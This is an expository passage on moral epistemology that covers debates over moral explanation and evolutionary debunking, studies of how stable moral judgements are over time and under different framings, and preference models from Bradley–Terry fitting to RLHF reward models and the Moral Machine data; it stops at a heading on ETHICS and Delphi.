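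MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sturgeon, "Moral Explanations"* (2009) sets out the test behind these examples. If a fact is irrelevant to an explanation, the thing explained would have happened even without that fact. The test here is whether the observer would still have condemned the children if they had not been acting wrongly. Sturgeon says she would not. Two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way, so the children would have had to be doing something else, such as stroking the cat. Sturgeon adds that this depends on the observer. Someone who dislikes children and assumes they are always up to no good would have condemned them whatever they were doing. She is like the judge who says "wrong" equally often about both kinds of act, and the wrongness of what the children did does not explain her judgement.

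Harman might have meant a different test, in which the petrol, the fire and the cat's pain stay the same but burning the cat was not wrong. The observer would surely still have condemned it. Sturgeon grants this, but says the physicist fails the same test. If physics were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, the physicist would still have looked at the trail and thought "proton". Sturgeon concludes that Harman has found no special problem for ethics, since moral facts pass the first test and physical facts also fail the second.

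Harman answered in 1986 that Sturgeon's first test is too easy, because it would give the same result if wrongness were a by-product of cruelty that never affected anything. He wanted a believable account of how an act's wrongness could affect the person who condemns it. Nobody believes, for instance, that wrongness alters the light reflected into her eyes. The physicist can give such an account for the proton in some detail.

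Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, agrees that Sturgeon's examples do not help anyone who thinks, as Ross did, that moral facts are neither natural facts nor dependent on human minds. Such a person will say that Hitler's racism, paranoia and megalomania explain what he did, and that "depravity" is shorthand for them. If these traits alone explain his actions just as well, the simpler explanation leaves out the moral fact.

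Sturgeon thought that being depraved consists in having such traits, as being water consists in being H₂O. If moral properties are natural ones in this way, the challenge is much easier to meet. Harman accepted something like this in 1977, when he noted that facts about the average American never explain what anyone observes about a particular American. People still have evidence about the average American, because facts about individuals determine what the average is. Wrongness might likewise reduce to something observable, such as frustrating more preferences than necessary. But someone must still find out *which* natural property wrongness is. Chemists identified water by experiment, whereas a philosopher who proposes that wrongness is the frustration of preferences will probably test the proposal against moral judgements, and the original question was whether those judgements are evidence.

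The likelihood condition is less demanding than Harman's. Schechter points out that a person who sees a pot of water on a hot stove can know that the water will boil, although the boiling has not happened yet and so cannot explain her belief. The heat explains both her belief and the boiling. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, similarly argues that a fact can confirm a claim that does not help explain it. On her account, experience could confirm moral claims even if moral facts cause nothing and could not have been otherwise.

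In the cat example, the idea is that pointless cruelty both makes the act wrong and causes the observer to condemn it. She will therefore condemn wrong acts more often than innocent ones, so the ratio is above 1 and her verdicts are evidence even though, as Harman noted, the wrongness itself does not cause them. This is a good answer to Harman's claim that a moral judgement is evidence only about the person who makes it, but it assumes that pointless cruelty is wrong. The observer's reaction will not convince anyone who doubts this, and neither will studying her psychology.

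### Confidence and credibility

In 1979 Richard Brandt raised a similar doubt about reflective equilibrium. Its defenders begin with the judgements in which a person has most confidence, but Brandt saw no reason to suppose that her confidence in a judgement matches its credibility. If it does not, adjusting her principles and judgements until they agree may produce only a consistent fiction. Brandt's alternative, as Haji describes it, was to restate ethical questions in non-moral terms clear enough for science to answer. That avoids relying on moral judgements, but it requires showing that the restated question is the one people were asking.

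One reply is that coherence itself provides support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person in wide equilibrium typically has more credible views than someone whose opinions are half-formed and contradictory. But the arithmetic of the five judges shows that agreement can turn weak evidence into strong evidence only if the judgements have some connection with the truth. If each of the five judgements has a ratio of 1, their product is still 1, however well they agree. If each has a ratio of 1.5 and they are independent, the odds rise from evens to about 7.6 to 1, or 88 per cent. Rules for filtering out hasty or self-interested judgements help only if calm and disinterested judgements are connected with the truth.

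Scanlon replies that Brandt focuses too much on the starting point, when the justification comes from examining and revising judgements. The calm and confident believer in random killing may still hold her view at the end of this process. The encyclopedia compares her to a scientist who is immovably committed to creationism and reaches unreasonable findings despite apparently following scientific procedure. The comparison is a fair defence of the method, which need not guarantee success to everyone. It is a weaker defence of the inputs, because other scientists can show fossils and rock strata to the creationist, while her critics have only their own moral judgements to show her.

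Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, complains that most replies to Brandt avoid his objection. He quotes Norman Daniels's admission that a satisfactory set of credentials for the reliability of considered judgements would be welcome, and tries to supply such credentials. He treats some moral intuitions as foundations that need no support from other beliefs but can still be mistaken, and adds a competent judge and three filters to separate good intuitions from bad ones.

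Others think that people can start from their moral judgements without first showing that they are reliable. Galan Tames (2018), in *Intuitions about Cases and Principles*, argues that a person should give some credence to whatever seems plausible to her, and that verdicts on cases can seem just as plausible as general principles. He says there is no reason at the outset of an inquiry to think that verdicts on cases are systematically unreliable. Harman came to hold that the beliefs a person starts with have a privileged status, so on Schechter's reading his challenge is best understood as a claim about when such a belief loses its justification.

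Default trust in one's own judgement seems unavoidable in practice, since a person who refused to use her judgement until she had proof that it was reliable could never begin. This trust explains why she may reasonably hold a belief, but it does not show that the belief is likely to be true. It is also reasonable only until she finds a reason for distrust, and some philosophers and psychologists think the way moral judgements arise is such a reason.

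### Moral dilemmas in a brain scanner

In 2001 the psychologist Joshua Greene and four colleagues published a brain-imaging study in *Science*. Two groups of nine people read 60 dilemmas in a scanner and pressed a button to say whether a proposed action was appropriate. Some dilemmas had no moral content. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would probably cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm would not come from redirecting an existing threat. Pushing the man off the footbridge was personal, and turning the trolley was impersonal.

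Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked with emotion, and less in areas linked with working memory. People who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected one. Greene and his colleagues suggested that those who approved had to overcome an emotional response first. This would help explain why so many people accept turning the trolley but not pushing the man.

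The response times turned out to be weak evidence. In 2009 Jonathan McGuire and colleagues re-analysed them dilemma by dilemma and found that the difference disappeared when they excluded a few cases. These were hardly dilemmas, so nearly everyone had quickly rejected the action. Greene accepted the correction but pointed to later results, including a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed people down when they approved of harming one person to save more, but not when they disapproved. The re-analysis did not affect the brain-imaging results. But the personal and impersonal dilemmas differed in many ways besides the kind of harm, so those results cannot show that physical closeness, or any other single feature, caused the emotion.

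Even if the emotional explanation is right, the verdict may still be reliable, because emotions often respond to things that matter. A walker who freezes at the sight of a snake is acting on fear, and snakes are dangerous often enough for that fear to be useful. To discredit the footbridge verdict, a critic has to argue that the emotion responds to something irrelevant to whether pushing the man is wrong.

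In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Peter Singer argued that humans evolved a strong aversion to close-quarters violence because, for most of human history, people could kill one another only at close quarters. Redirecting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two, far too short a time for a comparable aversion to evolve. Singer concluded that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago.

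This last step is a moral judgement. Neither brain scans nor the theory of evolution can show that the method of killing is morally irrelevant. The philosopher Selim Berker made this point against both Greene and Singer in 2009, and added that once a critic has established what is morally irrelevant, the neuroscience contributes little to the argument. That may go slightly too far, because someone might be sure that closeness is irrelevant but need an experiment to find out that it was influencing her. But Berker is right that the experiment could not have shown her that closeness was irrelevant.

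Even if Singer's argument succeeds, it only removes support for the verdict it discredits. Suppose someone's reaction to pushing the man raised her odds that it is wrong from evens to 4 to 1. If she then learns that she would have reacted the same way whether or not it was wrong, she should go back to evens. She would still need an argument for saving the greater number to conclude that she ought to push him.

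### Do the general principles survive?

Singer has such an argument. It rests on principles that he regards as products of reason and thinks evolution does not undermine. One is that five deaths are worse than one, other things being equal. Another, which he takes from Sidgwick, is that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. Galan Tames notes that Singer uses even his most famous example, a child drowning in a shallow pond, to illustrate his principles and not to justify them.

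The principle of impartiality may be an exception. Natural selection is unlikely to have made people care for distant strangers as much as for their own children, so the belief that strangers matter equally probably did not arise because it helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed this defence in 2012. They still need a reason to think that the kind of reflection behind this belief leads to moral truth, because ruling out one unreliable origin does not show that the belief has a reliable one. A utilitarian also has to say what is good for people. The obvious candidates are pleasure and the absence of pain, and natural selection easily explains why humans would think pain bad. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that an argument from evolution is therefore hard to confine to the judgements that utilitarians dislike.

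In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street argues against everyone who thinks truths about value are independent of what people value. Natural selection has strongly influenced human values. Ancestors who felt they had reason to look after their children, for example, left more descendants than those who did not. Street asks whether this influence was connected to those independent truths at all.

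If natural selection shaped human values without any relation to moral truth, Street argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up near it. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths, which Street thinks is a poor scientific hypothesis. Parents who look after their children leave more descendants whether or not they ought to look after them, so the moral truth adds nothing to the explanation. Harman had made a similar argument about a person who sees children set fire to a cat and judges it wrong. The observer's psychology is enough to explain that judgement, whether or not the act is wrong.

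Street concludes that moral truths depend on what people value. Natural selection would then have shaped the truths along with the judgements, and no coincidence would need explaining. Those who think the truths are independent of what people value can give a reply like the one about cruelty and the cat. David Enoch suggests that survival is generally good. Selection favours beliefs that promote survival, so these beliefs will tend to be true even though their truth did not cause them. If he is right, natural selection has not led human values away from the truth. But he relies on the judgement that survival is good, which natural selection would have produced whether or not it was true.

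The arguments from origins therefore differ in scope. A selective argument like Singer's needs a moral premise about which influences are irrelevant, so it relies on some moral judgements to discredit others. Street's argument relies on none, but it casts as much doubt on Singer's principles as on the verdict on the footbridge, and it applies only if moral truth is independent of human values.

Folke Tersman replies to Singer that wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate such findings, whether a person excludes the suspect judgements at the start or revises them later. The person can treat experiments on the order and wording of cases in the same way. This reply works well against the selective argument, because the person still has other judgements she can use to decide what is irrelevant. It does little to answer Street, who challenges every judgement and so leaves the person none from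 which to start the correction.

### Checking the instrument

Scientists who distrust an instrument can calibrate it by comparing its readings with independent measurements. In a 1998 paper on reflective equilibrium, the philosopher Robert Cummins used the example of Galileo's telescope. Sceptics who doubted the mountains on the moon could point the telescope at a distant object on earth, then go and look at the object themselves. Cummins argued that philosophers cannot do this with intuitions, because they would need some other way of reaching the truth, and if they had one they would not need the intuitions.

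The second half of this argument is too hasty. After Galileo had tested his telescope on earthly objects, he still needed it to study the moon, which nobody could visit. Similarly, a moral philosopher would need to check only some judgements independently before she could trust others of the same kind. But it is an open question whether anybody can independently check even a few moral judgements.

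People can check the factual beliefs behind a moral judgement. If a woman condemns the sale of a medicine because she thinks the medicine harms patients, a clinical trial can show whether it does. But even if the trial confirms the harm, it doesn't show whether harm of this kind makes the sale wrong.

Disagreement gives another partial check. In Hauser and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent said that Ned may turn the trolley onto the looping track and the rest said that he may not. If the question has a single correct answer, at most 55 per cent of respondents got it right, which is barely better than chance. Calculating this upper limit on the group's reliability in a particular case requires no independent measurement of what is right. Agreement sets no corresponding lower limit, because the 89 per cent who agreed that a bystander may turn the trolley could all be wrong.

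One might instead test a method of judging on cases where the answer seems beyond doubt. Cloos uses slavery as a case study for his revised reflective equilibrium. Presumably most people today would reject any filter for moral judgements that accepted a slave-owner's approval of slavery and excluded the objections to it. Such a test is a sensible precaution, but its standard is itself a moral judgement, and free people in many societies that kept slaves would have chosen a different standard.

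Defenders of intuition, including Ernest Sosa, reply that Cummins asks for more than any basic source of belief can provide. Nobody can check the senses without using them, or memory without relying on it. This is true, so a lack of outside calibration is not by itself a reason to give up moral judgement. Still, the senses can check one another. A stick that looks bent in water feels straight, and a man who misjudges the height of a step soon finds out. A person with mistaken moral views may never receive such a correction.

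Some philosophers' views of moral truth allow an independent measurement of whether moral judgements are accurate. If a moral claim is true when fully informed people would accept it after careful thought, researchers can at least approximate those conditions. They could collect quick verdicts, give the same people the relevant facts and a week to consider them, and count how many verdicts change. On this view, the count would roughly estimate how often the quick verdicts were wrong. For someone who agrees with Ross, it would measure only how often people changed their minds, and he would still have to ask whether the new verdicts were more accurate.

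## How stable moral judgements are when measured

Researchers have measured how often people change their moral verdicts by asking them about the same case twice, a few days apart, usually without giving them new facts in between. Psychologists call a judgement reliable if the person gives the same answer each time, and valid if the answer is right. Philosophers often call a way of forming beliefs "reliable" when it tends to produce true ones, which is closer to what psychologists mean by validity.

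Moral judgements can be reliable, meaning that they stay the same when the question is repeated, without being valid, or correct. A slave-owner who approved of slavery every time he was asked was reliable but wrong. A lack of reliability, however, limits validity. Suppose a woman is asked ten times which of two patients should get a kidney, and she chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice. If the question has one right answer, she was right either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of the time. Retesting can therefore expose some errors.

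Rawls's stability condition concerned agreement among competent judges. Retests check something more basic, which is whether one person agrees with herself.

### The same kidney choices on ten days

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. There were ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 such choices in each. In the first of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their criminal records. The second study used other features, such as time on the waiting list and obesity. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers switched which patient was on the left and reordered the features to make these pairs harder to recognise.

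Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy and three to be hard. In the second study, participants agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time on each easy pair, and individuals gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the hard pairs, individuals gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. In the first study, only one hard pair really divided people, and individuals gave their usual answer to it 90 per cent of the time. People therefore departed from their usual answer in 10 to 14 per cent of controversial choices, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18. Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

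Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight he gave to each feature, and used the weights to score both patients. The closer the two scores, the more often he changed his answer. The researchers point out that some of these people may have been indifferent. A person who thinks that two patients have equal claims can pick one today and the other tomorrow without changing his mind. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. On all three hard pairs in the second study, people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. A window also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time.

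The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, because 60 answers cannot determine a model exactly. To find out how much, Boerstler and colleagues fitted models in the same way to the answers of an invented decision-maker who always applied the same list of rules. Those models agreed on 88 to 89 per cent of pairs. The gap of 7 to 9 points suggests that real people changed how they decided, unless their way of choosing is harder to model than a list of rules.

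Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person on different days. These results come from just 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, after the researchers excluded anyone who had answered fewer than half of the questions.

### A larger study and four groups of people

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session again had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. Each patient now had eight features. In the two easiest repeated choices, one patient did better on seven of the eight. In one of these, the first patient would gain 15 years of life and the second only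 10, but the second did better on everything else, including having waited longer, having two children and having committed no crimes. In the two hardest, each patient did better on four.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and more often in the harder cases. These figures slightly understate the instability, because the researchers had to work out each person's usual answer from the same few responses. Someone who completed three sessions saw each repeated case six times. If he had tossed a coin every time, he would usually have chosen one patient more often than the other by chance, and on average he would have seemed to depart from his usual answer 34 per cent of the time rather than 50.

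A person can also change how she weighs the features, which six repeated cases may not reveal. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a model to all 60 of a person's answers from each session. They applied the models from two sessions to 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often both picked the same patient. They then corrected for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

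If two models agree on 85 per cent of pairs and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their stability is 0.35/0.50, or 0.7. Identical models score 1. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave them four groups.

| Answers to repeated cases | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
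|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on relatively few features at first, and on fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features throughout and kept changing their weights |

"Unstable" here means less stable than the typical participant, so about half the people would count as unstable on each measure however consistent everyone was. The two measures also overlap. If someone answers at random in one session, the model fitted to that session will differ from the others even if her moral outlook has not changed. This overlap probably helps explain why most people were stable on both measures or unstable on both.

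Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict each person's choices, using 80 per cent of the answers for training and the rest for testing. One was a neural network based on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method of turning choices between pairs into scores. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the two groups that were unstable on only one measure, the difference was about 5 points. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everybody's answers together. Its error rates for the most and least stable groups differed by only 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models in every group. For people unstable on both measures, predictions also tended to get worse with time since the training session.

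### Noise or moral learning

If a respondent's answers change, an engineer who wants a model to match the respondent's moral views has to decide which answers to use. Keswani and colleagues ask whether to use the earlier ones, the later ones, some combination or none of them. The right choice depends on why the answers changed. The earlier answers are more representative if the respondent got tired, but the later ones are if making the choices helped the respondent work out what they think.

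The people who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired of reading about eight of them, or they may have concluded that most of the features should not affect who gets a kidney. Philosophers would treat these explanations very differently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, note that instability need not worry philosophers if people changed their minds for reasons, since reflective equilibrium requires that kind of revision.

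Choices alone can rule out some explanations for why a person's answers change. Suppose someone picks patient A the first five times she sees a case and patient B the next five. There are 252 ways to arrange five As and five Bs, and only two of them put all of one letter first, so random slips would rarely produce this sequence. But either tiredness or reflection could produce it. No number of choices would be enough to tell these two explanations apart, because they differ in what led the person to change.

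Asking people why they changed particular answers would help. Participants who finished all five sessions described how they had made their decisions, but the final questionnaire did not include this question. Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. That may not be enough, since most of the people Hauser and colleagues asked could not adequately explain their own differing verdicts. And even if someone sincerely reports that she changed her mind after reflection, her new answer may be worse than her old one.

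### How instability limits prediction

Whatever its cause, instability limits how well anyone can predict a person's answers. Suppose she gives her usual answer to a case with probability *p*, independently each time. A fixed prediction, one that stays the same whenever the case comes up, will be right with probability *p* if it matches her usual answer and 1 − *p* if it does not. So no fixed prediction can be right more often than *p*. Two of her own answers agree if both are the usual one, which has probability *p*², or if neither is, which has probability (1 − *p*)²:

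P(two sittings agree) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Keswani and colleagues' range of 6 to 20 per cent corresponds to values of *p* from 0.94 to 0.80. The probability that answers from two sittings match is 0.89 when *p* is 0.94, but only 0.68 when *p* is 0.80.

A model can therefore predict a person's next answer better than her previous answer does. If she gives her usual answer with probability *p* = 0.80, a model that has identified that answer is right 80 per cent of the time, whereas her last answer matches her next one 68 per cent of the time. The model does better only because it averages out her departures from her usual answer, and it would do just as well if that answer were morally mistaken.

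These figures apply to one person and one case. For a group, the limit on prediction is the average of everyone's *p*, but agreement between sittings also depends on how much *p* varies from person to person. If half the group always give the same answer and the other half have a *p* of 0.60, the average is still 0.80, but two sittings agree 76 per cent of the time.

The formula also makes it easier to compare studies. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, each about sacrificing one person to save five. On the footbridge case, 10 per cent moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other, and 20 per cent did so on a dilemma labelled "Gas". These figures count disagreements between two sittings, whereas the 20 per cent that Keswani and colleagues found in their least stable case counts departures from a usual answer. If we ignore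 people who chose the midpoint and assume that everyone is equally stable, a 20 per cent reversal rate implies a *p* of about 0.89, which makes the "Gas" dilemma about as stable as Boerstler and colleagues' hard kidney choices.

A prediction can exceed this limit if it takes into account the circumstances in which the judgement is made. Suppose a man approves of turning the trolley unless he has just read about the footbridge. Knowing the order of the cases is then enough to predict his answer every time, though predictions that ignore the order will often be wrong.

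### Order, wording and expertise

Moral judgements that depend on the order of the cases are common even among professional philosophers. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Each person rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, a bystander diverted the trolley with a switch. In the other, the agent either pushed a man into the trolley's path or dropped him into it with a lever.

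People rated the switch 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Psychologists often express such a difference as *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the switch, *d* was 0.62, compared with 0.31 for dropping the man and 0.18 for pushing him. Order also affected whether people treated the cases alike. The share who gave the switch the same rating as pushing the man was 24 per cent when the switch came first and 45 per cent when it came second. Everyone had read both cases by the time they rated the second, so it is hard to attribute this difference to one group having more information.

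The order of the cases affected philosophers no less than other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated their two cases alike when the switch case came first, against 56 per cent when it came second. The effect was not detectably different for those who said they had a stable opinion beforehand. Half of the participants were told to reflect and to consider other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but order affected them just as much.

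The same people also judged two ways of dealing with a disease expected to kill 800. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79 per cent chose it when they were described as the equivalent numbers of deaths. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it rational to respond to the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have affected answers to the second problem people saw as much as the first, but its effect on the second was weaker.

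General principles may be less sensitive to order. Among philosophers who read the switch case first, 59 per cent thought it worse to kill as a means than as a side effect, compared with 62 per cent of those who read it second. But an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a gap of 16 points on this principle, so the evidence is mixed. A later test of five framing effects, described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found that such effects influence both moral philosophers and laypeople.

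### How many judgements does the framing decide?

A framing effect can be statistically significant and still change few people's verdicts. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, used published experiments to estimate how many verdicts framing leaves unchanged. In one experiment, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. When participants read the version with a stranger first, 88 per cent judged it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. When they read the version with a friend first, 66 per cent did. Demaree-Cotton treated the 22-point difference as the chance that order had decided a person's answer, which left 78 per cent of answers unaffected. Across the experiments that found a significant effect, an average of 80 per cent were unaffected. She thought this was probably good enough to trust such judgements initially, and expected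 everyday judgements to be more stable than judgements about strange dilemmas. The 99 per cent stability of the easy kidney choices is consistent with this.

But 80 per cent is an upper limit, because most of these experiments compare two groups of people, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the car example, 34 per cent might have changed their answer in one direction and 12 per cent in the other. The groups would still differ by 22 points, but the answers of 46 per cent would have depended on the order. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) similarly object in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that a difference between groups is not the probability that the frame changes a randomly chosen person's judgement.

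A verdict that framing doesn't change may still be wrong. Demaree-Cotton uses "reliable" in the philosopher's sense of tending to be correct, but her figure measures only how many people would give the same answer under either framing. If changing the frame reverses a fifth of people's verdicts, each of those people must be wrong under one of the two frames, so a tenth of all verdicts, averaged over both frames, are wrong for that reason alone. The experiments don't show how many of the other four-fifths are right.

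McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, that compared positive wording such as "lives saved" with negative wording such as "lives lost". In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average *d* was 0.50. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the published record, and correcting for them reduced *d* to 0.22. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.22 means that the average person under one wording would score higher than 59 per cent of people under the other, compared with 50 per cent if wording made no difference. The correction involves guessing what the missing studies would have found, so the true figure is uncertain.

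Giving both versions to the same person is a better way to find out whose judgement changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four types of framing in an earlier paper, *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. How people are asked can also reverse their verdict. *Moral preference reversals* reports that when people judged acts separately, they rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they compared the two acts side by side, the order reversed, even when the same people made both kinds of judgement.

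Counting only reversed verdicts misses changes in how strongly people hold their verdicts. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that these changes matter too. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest, 48 per cent of people changed their rating of the footbridge case, although only 10 per cent crossed the midpoint of the scale. This is a problem for anyone who follows Knight's advice to weight judgements by confidence, because the weights may be less stable than the verdicts.

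The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests a different explanation of framing effects. People may hold several stable intuitions that conflict, and the wording of a question may determine which one they express. If so, repeating a question in the same words would produce very consistent answers and hide the conflict. Researchers would have to vary the wording to find it.

### How verdicts on sentences compare

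Linguists have faced similar doubts about their data, since many published claims rest on the judgements of an author and a few colleagues. In 2013, Jon Sprouse, Carson Schütze and Diogo Almeida tested such judgements using a random sample of about 150 contrasts between more and less acceptable sentences, drawn from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. More than 900 people without training in linguistics judged the sentences. Their judgements matched the published ones for about 95 per cent of the contrasts, with a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points.

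This 95 per cent and the 80 to 94 per cent in the kidney study measure different things, so they don't show that grammatical judgements are more stable than moral ones. Sprouse and his colleagues checked whether the average answers of a large group matched a linguist's published claim, whereas Keswani and colleagues checked whether individuals repeated their own answers. Individual lapses largely cancel out in a group average, so a contrast between two sentences can replicate every time even if many people change their answers. Sprouse and his colleagues also tested which of two sentences is *better*, and that is easier to replicate than a verdict that one sentence is acceptable.

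The closest moral equivalent is the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases, which held in every country that Awad and colleagues studied. That is consistent enough to satisfy a linguist, but it is one famous contrast, not a random sample. A proper comparison would ask a large group of people about a random selection of verdicts from ethics journals, then ask the same people again.

Measured stability also depends on which cases are chosen. Linguists often build theories on contrasts they find clear, then use the theory to settle doubtful sentences. Boerstler and colleagues deliberately included hard choices, and moral philosophers often argue about cases because thoughtful people disagree over them. When the kidney choices were easy, people answered about as consistently as anyone could expect, which supports Rawls's early plan of deriving principles from the easier cases first.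 But an engineer can learn only so much from easy cases because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, hard choices reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another, and her answers to them are the least stable.

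## Models that predict moral judgements and what their accuracy shows

To find out how a person trades one consideration against another, engineers usually fit a model to her choices. The model gives each option a score, and predicts that she will usually choose the option with the higher one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Keswani and colleagues used for their kidney choices, links the scores to her choices like this:

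ln [P(A) / P(B)] = s(A) − s(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that she chooses A and B, and s(A) and s(B) are their scores. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. If the scores are equal, each option has a probability of 50 per cent. If A scores one point more than B, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 and the probability of A is 73 per cent.

In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of an option's features. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for each year of life a patient would gain and 0.8 for each child who depends on him. Patient A would gain 15 years and has no children, so he scores 3.0. Patient B would gain 10 years and has two children, so he scores 2.0 + 1.6 = 3.6. The difference is −0.6, which gives patient A a 35 per cent chance of getting the kidney.

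Engineers know the answers but not the weights, so they have to infer the weights from the answers. Suppose she chose patient A. The weights above gave that answer a probability of 35 per cent. Reducing the weight on children to 0.4 lowers patient B's score to 2.8 and raises the probability of her answer to 55 per cent. Software makes such adjustments using all her answers at once, until it finds the weights that make the whole set of answers most probable.

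The ratio of the weights describes her priorities. In the first version, one child counts for as much as four years of life. Doubling both weights leaves this ratio unchanged but lowers patient A's chance from 35 to 23 per cent, so larger weights describe someone who applies the same priorities more consistently.

### From comparisons to a language model

In these studies, each kidney patient is described by a short list of numbers. A chatbot's reply is text, so engineers replace the weighted sum with a neural network, called a reward model, that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score. They use the same formula to adjust the network until differences between its scores match people's choices.

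Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes reinforcement learning with human feedback, a method in which companies use reward models to train language models. Annotators rank a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as how harmful they are. Engineers combine the rankings where several annotators rank the same outputs, and fit a reward model to the results. They then fine-tune the language model to make it more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the rankings without a separate reward model.

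The reward model stands in for the annotators during this last stage, so its mistakes are more serious than a pollster's. Fine-tuning pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, which may include kinds of output that no annotator compared. A reward model could match annotators' choices in nine out of ten test comparisons and still give high scores to replies they would have rejected.

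### Fifteen million decisions about a self-driving car

The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine's main experiment, in which visitors from over 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups combined twenty kinds of character, including a girl, a female doctor and a dog. The researchers fitted several models, including a neural network, to 80 per cent of the decisions and tested them on the rest. All except the neural network used the Bradley–Terry formula and differed only in how they scored each group.

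| Model | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0 |
| A value for each character, added up | 71.9 |
| Both | 75.6 |
| Both, with further principles that the researchers added | 76.8 |
| Neural network | 76.8 |
| Looking up the more popular answer to each dilemma | 80.4 |

An accuracy of 76.8 per cent is better than it looks, because visitors disagreed with one another and no model that ignores who is answering could predict every decision. Always predicting the more popular answer is right only 80.4 per cent of the time, and even that overstates how well the method would predict new answers, because it was tested on the same answers used to determine which was more popular.

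Agrawal and colleagues found the missing principles by comparing their simple model with the neural network instead of with the data. Researchers normally improve a model by studying the cases where it is furthest from the data, but some of those cases are just noise. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas no more than about a quarter did. Agrawal and colleagues reasoned that the network, trained on millions of answers, had smoothed out most of this noise. The simple model often predicted that people would sacrifice humans who were crossing illegally to save animals that were crossing legally, so the researchers added a principle that favours humans over animals. After four rounds of such additions, the simple model predicted as accurately as the network, and a person could read every principle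 and weight in it.

### ETHICS and Delphi

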